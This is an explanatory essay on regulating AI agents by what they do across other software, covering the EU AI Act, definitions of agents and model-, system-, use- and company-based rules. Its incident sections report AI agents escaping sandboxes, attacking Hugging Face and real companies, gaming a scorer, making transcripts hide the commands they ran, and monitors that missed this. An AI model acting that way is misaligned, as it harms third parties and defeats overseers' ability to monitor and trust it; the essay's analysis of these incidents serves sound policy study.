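# Regulating AI systems by what they do across other software

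## How AI systems act through other software, and the rules they meet

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software with little human involvement. Agents read mailboxes, change records, run code and make payments, often in services that belong to other companies. Lawmakers wrote most AI rules for models that return an answer or products with one fixed purpose. Regulating an AI system by what it does across other software means attaching legal duties to what the system changes in that software, as well as to the text or scores it produces.

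The model is the trained program that turns an input into text, code or some other output. An output changes nothing until a person or another program uses it, whereas an action changes something outside the AI system, for example by deleting a file, sending a message or moving money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on liability for harm, illustrates the difference with two requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email gets a text and then decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference may find that it has compared airlines, entered the card details and bought the ticket without asking anything further. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws the same contrast by calling language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots".

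### From a model's text to an action

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it acts through the software around it. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how public bodies define agents, describes that software as a loop. The model receives the user's goal and a list of available tools, then generates text. If the text is a request to one of those tools (a tool call), the software detects it and passes it to the outside service, which returns a search result, a confirmation or an error message. The software adds this response to the model's input, and the model generates text again. The cycle repeats until a stopping point, such as when the task is finished or the number of steps reaches a limit.

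An agent's power depends heavily on the software around the model. As Osmond and Jego point out, the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older, smaller one has a great deal once a developer runs it in a loop and lets it alter a database. The model usually stays the same while the agent works. What vendors market as the agent's memory is mostly stored text that the software puts back into the model's input. Emails and web pages enter the input the same way. Because the user's instruction and a stranger's message both reach the model as text, a message from outside can change what the agent does next.

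A tool call works only if the outside service accepts it, and for anything private the service requires a credential. This may be a password or a token, which is a string of characters that the service issues to a particular program and can later cancel. The credential determines the agent's permission, which is what it can technically read, change or spend. For example, one token might only let an agent view a calendar, while another might let it approve payments. Authorisation is the legal right to access or act on a computer system. It may be narrower than permission, just as a cleaner whose key opens every office has no right to search the desks.

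Developers used to write a separate connector for each service they wanted an agent to reach. Common connection standards remove most of that work. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A service that supports it lists its tools in a standard format, with a description of each tool and the information it needs. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and call the tools. According to Yao, a single agent can now work across dozens of services in one session. The protocol standardizes requests, but how much the agent can do still depends on the credentials behind the connection. Some agents need no connector. According to Kolt, OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, worked by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a person would. A service may have trouble telling such an agent from a customer.

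### An invoice paid to the wrong account

Suppose a firm tells an agent to pay its overdue invoices. The agent has access to the firm's mailbox and its accounting software, which can start bank transfers. The agent searches the mailbox and reads 40 emails. One is a forgery that appears to come from a regular supplier and announces a new bank account. The agent's next tool call replaces the supplier's bank details in the accounting software, and the following call pays €4,800 to the fraudster. The accounting software confirms both actions, and the agent reports the invoice as paid.

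Four companies had a part in this:

- The model developer trained the model that generated the text of each tool call.
- The agent provider built the loop, wrote the agent's standing instructions and chose which kinds of tool it could use.
- The deploying firm connected its own mailbox and accounts, granted the permissions and gave the order to pay.
- The accounting-software supplier made neither the model nor the agent. Its program received two properly formed requests with a valid credential and carried them out.

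A company like the last of these is a tool supplier. The bank that moved the money and the genuine supplier, who has not yet been paid, fall outside the four roles. One company often fills two of the roles, because the large AI developers also sell agents that run on their own models.

The example is invented, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the accounting agent among the most common types. This agent extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment. The invented firm left out the approval step. An agent can also commit money that nobody meant to spend when no forgery is involved. Yao retells a *New York Times* story from March 2026 about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed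 to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has a general AI statute, but the United States and the United Kingdom do not. Some US states have passed narrower laws, such as California's AB 316, which stops a defendant from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself. The United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law.

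The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act sorts systems into four levels. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. It requires some other systems to be identified as AI to the people dealing with them, and leaves the rest unregulated.

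High-risk systems fall into two groups, with different dates and duties. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, when the AI system is the product or a safety component of it. Classification depends largely on the purpose the system's maker intends for it. Nannini and colleagues read the Act as making an accounting agent high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, so an agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk.

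The Act assigns duties to companies according to their role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the invoice case, the agent provider is the AI system's provider and the firm is its deployer. The model developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. The Act therefore sets separate duties for the agent and the model underneath it.

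The accounting-software supplier has neither role. The Act applies to such suppliers mainly when their tool is part of a high-risk system. In that case, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An invoice agent that is not high-risk does not require such an agreement.

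Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts many open-source models from that duty. Stricter duties to manage risk apply to models "with systemic risk". A model falls into that class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if the Commission designates it. The Act does take account of agents in this designation, where a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, according to the European Commission's official answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*.

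Supervision is split in a similar way. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended text, it also supervises most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, while national authorities still supervise most of the others. When the model's developer and the agent's provider are separate, as in the invoice case, the Commission would normally supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent.

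The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the dates for high-risk systems. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
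| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026, so the delay is sixteen months. Lawmakers justified it by saying that many national authorities were not ready, and that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance were not ready either. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament. As Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, points out, the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so late standards should not delay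 the duties again.

An agent that screens job applicants is thus subject today to the bans and, where it deals with people directly, to the transparency duties. The rules on logs and human oversight reach it only in December 2027. Even then they may pass it by for a while, because a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 in any case.)

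### Competing definitions of an agent

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's preliminary view is that agents need no category of their own, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both already cover it. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" once, without defining it. The term appears under a catch-all heading for emerging technologies, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

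Nannini and colleagues think the omission is deliberate and sensible, because a law about systems in general does not need rewriting each time engineers find a new way to build one. Osmond and Jego are much less satisfied. In March 2026 they compared eleven frameworks, from the AI Act to a Bank of Singapore press release, and found that the descriptions disagree on basic points.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses the term "agentic AI" only for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. A Commission report on the European market likewise describes agentic AI as a multi-agent system. The invoice agent is one model in a loop, so it would meet neither definition. It would meet New Zealand's, which covers systems that carry out tasks by designing their own workflow and using available tools, and probably the ICO's, which starts from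 a language model combined with other tools. Guidance from New South Wales describes an agent as adapting continuously through learning. Read strictly, that would exclude most agents in use, because their models do not change as they work.

Few of these texts are legally binding. The Supervisor's is a technical description and the ICO's is early guidance, so their disagreement matters mainly to whoever borrows wording from them for the next statute. Osmond and Jego propose their own definition, but it also has problems. It describes a system as "perceiving context" and "planning", although they criticise regulators at length for describing software in the language of human thought. It also partly defines an agentic system by its operation within prescribed instructions and guardrails. A court that took this literally might conclude that an agent that broke through its guardrails was no longer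 an agentic system, which regulators presumably would not want.

Osmond and Jego also object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the AI Act's definition of an AI system. They hold that autonomy is not a matter of degree, since a developer either has put the model in a loop with tools or has not. Nannini and colleagues think the phrase fits agents well, because some need a person to confirm every action and others need no confirmation. Both descriptions seem right about different things. The loop is either present or absent, but Osmond and Jego themselves equate autonomy with the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the tool call, and a developer can add that step for some calls and not others. The invoice agent, for example, could have been allowed to read all 40 emails freely but required to get a person's approval before changing a bank account.

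## Why judging outputs alone can miss the harm

Requiring approval before an agent changes a bank account works because a person can read the request while it is still text. If reviewers could spot every harmful action this way, regulators could keep judging models by what they write, and agents would require few new rules. How much such a check can catch depends partly on where an output ends and an action begins.

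### Where an output ends and an action begins

An output changes nothing by itself. A tool call turns it into an action only if an outside service carries out the request and this changes something outside the AI system. The invoice agent's tool calls to search the mailbox and read 40 emails changed nothing, so they were not actions. The agent acted twice, when it replaced the supplier's bank details and when it sent the money.

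System-level behaviour is the whole sequence of outputs, tool calls and actions, and their combined effect across the connected services. In the invoice case, the payment did harm only because the bank details had been changed beforehand. Someone who looked at the payment alone would have seen a firm paying a known supplier the right amount.

Copying fits these definitions badly. An agent that downloads a confidential file changes nothing at the service that holds it, but a second copy now exists. If that copy stays inside the AI system, the download counts as a tool call but not as an action, though the file's owner would probably disagree. The download is part of the system-level behaviour whether or not it counts as an action.

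Text that a person copies and runs is easier to classify. If a chatbot writes a command that deletes old backups and an administrator pastes it into a terminal, the chatbot has produced an output and the administrator has acted. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, hold that when AI only analyses and presents information, regulatory responsibility does not shift, because a person at least in theory makes the final decision. They also see a clear risk that people will simply approve whatever the AI suggests, and they leave it to the regulated firm to counter this with training and procedures. The legal distinction still applies when people do this, but in practice an administrator who pastes in forty commands an hour without reading them differs little from an agent that runs them.

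When an agent writes and sends a defamatory email, the harm involves both the output and the action. A reviewer who knew the facts could have stopped the false statement at the draft stage, but the statement damages someone's reputation only after the agent sends it to others. Rules about actions would therefore have to work alongside rules about content.

Suppose a lender's model gives an application a score of 0.31, and an ordinary script rejects every application below 0.4. The model only returns a number, but the rejection is an action because it changes the applicant's record with no person involved. Whether the AI system took that action depends on whether the script counts as part of the system, and the lender could describe it either way. This setup has no agent, since the script applies one fixed rule in one step. Lenders automated decisions like this long before language models,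 so a law that covered only agents' actions would miss these decisions.

Two agents can also together cause harm even if neither does anything unlawful. Suppose one agent manages a delivery company's insurance and another trims its spending. The insurance agent orders a cheaper policy and cancels the old one from the end of the month. The spending agent finds that a policy is still in force and declines the new order as a duplicate. Each step is lawful and within the agent's permissions, and each message reads sensibly, but on the first of the month the vans go out uninsured. Only someone who saw both agents' records together would notice, and perhaps nobody would if the agents belonged to different companies.

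### Goals and means

Reed and colleagues separate "goal autonomy", the power to decide what to achieve, from "solution autonomy", the power to decide how. In their account, only the human user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means, so an agent with an ordinary goal can still do unexpected things. They connect this with what Nannini and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift", a shift in how an agent operates as its interactions accumulate. An agent that a firm tests in March may work differently in June, even with the same model.

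It is easier to check whether an agent achieved a goal than how it did so. Someone who orders an agent to pay the overdue invoices can check afterwards whether they are marked as paid. The order does not cover whether the agent may change a supplier's bank details in the process, and most people would not think to mention it.

### The argument for looking beyond outputs

The case for regulating actions as well as outputs runs roughly as follows:

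1. The harm that an output leads to depends on the permissions behind it and the surroundings in which it takes effect.
2. Steps that are harmless one by one can form a harmful sequence.
3. Some actions cannot be undone, so a check afterwards may come too late.
4. Checks on outputs are therefore not enough.

The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on the permissions behind it and the system it runs on. An instruction to delete and rebuild a database is routine on a test copy but disastrous on the version that customers use, and the wording can be identical in both cases. Sometimes the text does contain the deciding detail. According to Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the intruding agent made every destructive request to the company's cloud services with a setting that simulates the request without carrying it out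 (Fortune, 2026). A reader could see that setting in the requests, but no reader can tell from a command alone whether the credential behind it opens a test copy or the live database.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.975% of the time, which allows about one error in 4,000 steps. Real steps are not independent. An agent that has misread an email will probably go on misreading it, and one that receives an error message may correct itself, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 67%. Still, 99% accuracy on single outputs overstates how reliably an agent completes a long task.

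But the calculation concerns mistakes that a reviewer could find. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong steps before they take effect, the chance of an uncaught error at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through all 40 steps without one rises to about 96%. In the case of the uninsured vans, no step was wrong on its own, so a reviewer could judge every step correctly and still miss the harm.

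An output that nobody has used can usually be discarded without consequence, but once it becomes an action, how hard it is to reverse depends on the service it reached. A company can change a leaked password, but it cannot make people forget the files they read with it. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a deleted database can be restored if there is a backup.

Together these premises show that reading outputs one at a time is not enough if reviewers don't know what permissions the system had or what steps came before. The premises do not rule out a better-informed review of outputs, which gives opponents of the argument their strongest basis for objecting.

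### Every action begins as an output

A model produces only text, so every payment or deletion an agent makes begins as text. The software running the agent can hold a tool call until a person or a second model approves it. OpenAI already sells this with Codex, its coding agent. In "auto-review" mode, another model reads each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then either blocks it or asks the user. On this view, a regulator doesn't need a new category of conduct and can instead require companies to check outputs properly, including tool calls.

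This seems right about where to put the check, but a reviewer needs more than the text. To judge a request to delete a folder, the reviewer has to know which folder it is, what the credential allows and what the agent did earlier. A reviewer with that information is judging a proposed action, whatever the law calls it, so part of the disagreement is about wording. The remaining practical question is whether companies collect that information and whether a rule requires them to use it.

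A second objection comes from the wording of the EU AI Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to generate outputs, and lists as examples predictions, content, recommendations and "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". This use of "output" is broader than the definition above and covers both a tool call that moves money and the lender's automatic rejection. The wording makes it hard to argue that EU law treats AI as a machine for producing text.

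Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, quote the Article 3(1) definition in full and accept that most agents fall within it. They object to what follows in the Act, which they read as tacitly assuming that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between companies. They also find that accuracy, consistency and robustness, which the Act uses as proxies for good performance, fit agents poorly, although robustness comes closest. Article 3(1) therefore counters the claim that the Act ignores effects on the world, but it determines which systems the Act covers and does not by itself require anyone to examine a sequence of actions.

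### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left out many of the safeguards its customers get. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

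The best count of the agents comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI said the figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's run. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

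Hugging Face bore most of the harm. OpenAI's technical report states that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used passwords and tokens that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. Fifteen state attorneys general later wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

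A check on the agents' final answers would have caught none of this. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without exploiting the weakness. OpenAI's automatic scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so it would have recorded a success. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a stricter scorer that would read how they had obtained the flag. Breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores, but METR concludes that they did it mainly to find clues about the scorer they expected.

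Reading the agents' text as they worked would have done far better, and OpenAI's evidence supports the objectors on this point. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' "chain of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) on these tests. It calculates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for, but nothing in METR's report contradicts them.

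An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI later cleared the board without grasping its importance. Eleven days after the alert, agents rebuilt it, and the attack grew out of the rebuilt board.

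The incident also supports the claim that individually harmless steps can combine to cause harm. One of the earliest notes, from May, was only a question about whether anyone had a missing file. In July one agent reasoned that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Fortune reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, although together they opened a path. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by correlating many separate signals, which is a way of looking at behaviour across a whole system.

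Someone who reviews text also depends on the record being accurate. METR found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated, contained clear cases, though all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it was reading, unless the two organizations mean different logs.

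Reed and colleagues' division between human goals and machine means is also hard to maintain here. OpenAI set each agent one task, but agents then gave one another new tasks on the message board, and METR describes a single agent that sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group, so it is a stretch to describe their actions as a choice of means towards passing it.

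### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and Anthropic added a fourth in a later assessment. Each time, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left that access open.

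- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The later assessment adds that it deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for software written in Python. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
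- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had failed to abort its task.

These cases are hard to catch by reviewing outputs because most of the text suited the exercise. The test would have required the same commands in a sealed environment, and both Anthropic and the partner that built the tests believed the environment was sealed. Someone who shared that belief would have had little reason to object to any single command, though someone who read the whole Mythos 5 run might well have stopped it. In that run, the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks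 a human participant would have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three cases Anthropic studied in depth, though filters that strict would presumably also have blocked much of the legitimate test. The filters that stop dangerous autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of the three. A newer type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worries Anthropic most. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

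Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models' reasoning referred to a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after it reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and found that the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it inferred too much about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. A model's reasoning is also an output, so a reviewer who reads it still has to check the environment in which the model acted. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

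### Amazon's Kiro outage

The facts of this case are disputed. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let its AI coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. According to the *Financial Times*, as relayed by The Standard, the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

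Amazon rejects much of this. It says that only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, was briefly interrupted in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It blames access controls that someone had set wrongly, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also calls the newspaper's report of a second outage entirely false.

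Amazon offers its account as a defence of the AI tool, but the account fits the first premise of the argument well. If a wrongly configured role caused the outage, the harm came from the permission behind an instruction that might have been sensible elsewhere. A reviewer who knew the environment was live could have caught the instruction. Amazon seems to agree, since it now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems.

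Outsiders may find it hard to learn what part an AI tool played in a failure. Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents that at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in separate incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

### Project Vend

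Project Vend best shows how reasonable-looking outputs can add up to a bad result, though its losses were small. Anthropic says that in the original experiment, it and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, setting prices and managing the stock. The shop lost money. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and once offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. They stress that its failures did not result from a single wrong output.

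Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Then the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. According to the Journal's article, which To Vima republished, a reporter presented forged board papers that suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them and made everything free.

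A staff member who read the agents' messages stopped one bad plan. The agents were about to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The discounts were harder to catch, because a single discount for a friendly customer is normal business and the loss becomes visible only in the accounts. The agents' replies to the forged papers were reasonable given what they had read, so a reviewer would have had to know that the board had never met to spot the problem.

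The chief executive agent was a poor reviewer, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes the poor reviewing partly to the two agents sharing one underlying model and therefore many of the same blind spots. The same problem could affect any scheme in which one model approves another's tool calls. The 96% in the earlier calculation holds only if the reviewer does not tend to miss the same errors the agent makes. However, the models date from 2025, and OpenAI's results with auto-review are much more encouraging. As a safeguard, Anthropic gave the shop agent no way to make payments throughout the second phase in its offices, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

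### Incidents without a rate

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm, because a list of incidents leaves out the tasks that went well. Anthropic's July review is unusual in also counting the total number of runs. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But these were cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic had told the model to attack something and had removed its usual safeguards, so the rate may not hold for agents doing other work, such as paying invoices. The count was also incomplete, because the search had missed a set of transcripts that included the run behind the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training, and found nothing else as serious.

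METR's numbers have the same limitation. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched joined the message board, but many of those 1,200 had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Undetected incidents, however, make the count too low. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Duties to report incidents could reveal more of them, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the tasks that agents completed without harm.

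## What the law should attach to: the model, the system, the use or the company

Any legal duty, such as a duty to report incidents, needs a trigger, which is a fact that determines whether the duty applies and to whom. Lawmakers can base the trigger on the trained model, the system around it, how someone uses it, or the company that develops it.

| Object | Typical trigger | Who bears the duty |
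|---|---|---|
| Model | Training took more than a set number of operations | The model's developer |
| System | The system has certain functions, tools or permissions | Whoever builds or runs it |
| Use | Someone uses AI to hire, lend or diagnose | Mainly the organisation using it |
| Company | The developer spends more than a set sum on AI research | The developer, across all its activities |

Rules attached to the model can apply early, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office generally treats a model that produces language, or turns text into images or video, as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, and rules set at that level bind far fewer developers. Some faults are also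 easiest to fix in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeats sensitive training data, which one change to the model prevents more reliably than separate safeguards in every agent.

The case for regulating systems is that permissions and safeguards are part of the system. The invoice agent uses the same model whether or not a person has to approve new bank details, so a rule about models would apply equally to the safer setup and the one that lost €4,800. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading developers, defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models.

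Use rules follow the harm. A rule about lending can cover automatic rejections whatever software made them, and it leaves developers free to experiment.

Company rules cover what a developer does before it releases anything, including practices that have little to do with any one model, such as how it vets staff.

The AI Act already mixes these objects, since it has rules for general-purpose models and rules for systems that it selects largely by use.

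### When the class goes out of date

Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act's approach artifact-centric because it attaches duties to a particular model or system and assesses it largely before release. They object that an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change afterwards. For example, a firm might buy an invoice agent in January and let it read the mailbox and draft a payment list. If an employee connects it to the bank in June, the agent can then empty the account, even though its model, stated purpose and legal class haven't changed.

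The Act addresses this more than the example suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes testing models with tools attached and over sequences of actions, and continuing to monitor them after release. But these duties apply to the model's developer, who cannot foresee every combination of tools that a customer will set up, as Gardhouse and colleagues also point out. Their criticism seems strongest against classes based on purpose or training compute. It is much weaker against a rule that reclassifies a system when its permissions change. They want regulators to look at tools, permissions and interfaces, and to draw on contract, tort and financial law, but they leave the details to later work.

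### The case for regulating the company

Entity-based regulation places duties on a company because of the kind of developer it is. The fullest argument for it is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Its proposal covers only the most advanced AI and would not replace every other kind of rule.

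One example of a rule that attaches to the model is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that does better at many tasks when it has more computing power to work through each answer. Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many larger models at coding. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones, though it still recommends thresholds as an early screen.

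Counting the operations is also hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted. A law could instead name dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use rules because users cannot control some dangers. A customer can rarely detect deception that arose in training, and may be its victim. Use rules can also apply very broadly. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs and services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is a good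 argument against the bill's definition of a decision, but a rule limited to final decisions would largely avoid the problem.

Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs one by one because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships, but it regulates many financial firms as firms because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so nobody would need to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

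A developer could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that an attempt would be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier. Spending is still a proxy, and a developer that finds a much cheaper method could fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies' budgets to change more slowly than models do. That seems right, but it doesn't justify fixing the threshold for long. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for those firms.

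### A research model that attacks during a test

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and it breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A rule based on use would probably not cover this, because nobody was using the model to hire, lend or do anything else on a list of sensitive uses. A rule based on the company easily applies. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models.

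Whether model and system rules cover internal deployment depends on which event starts the duties. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, counts loss of control over internally deployed models among the gravest risks and argues that product-style regulation does not cover it. Whether that is true of the AI Act is a close question, which Pistillo (2025) examines article by article in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

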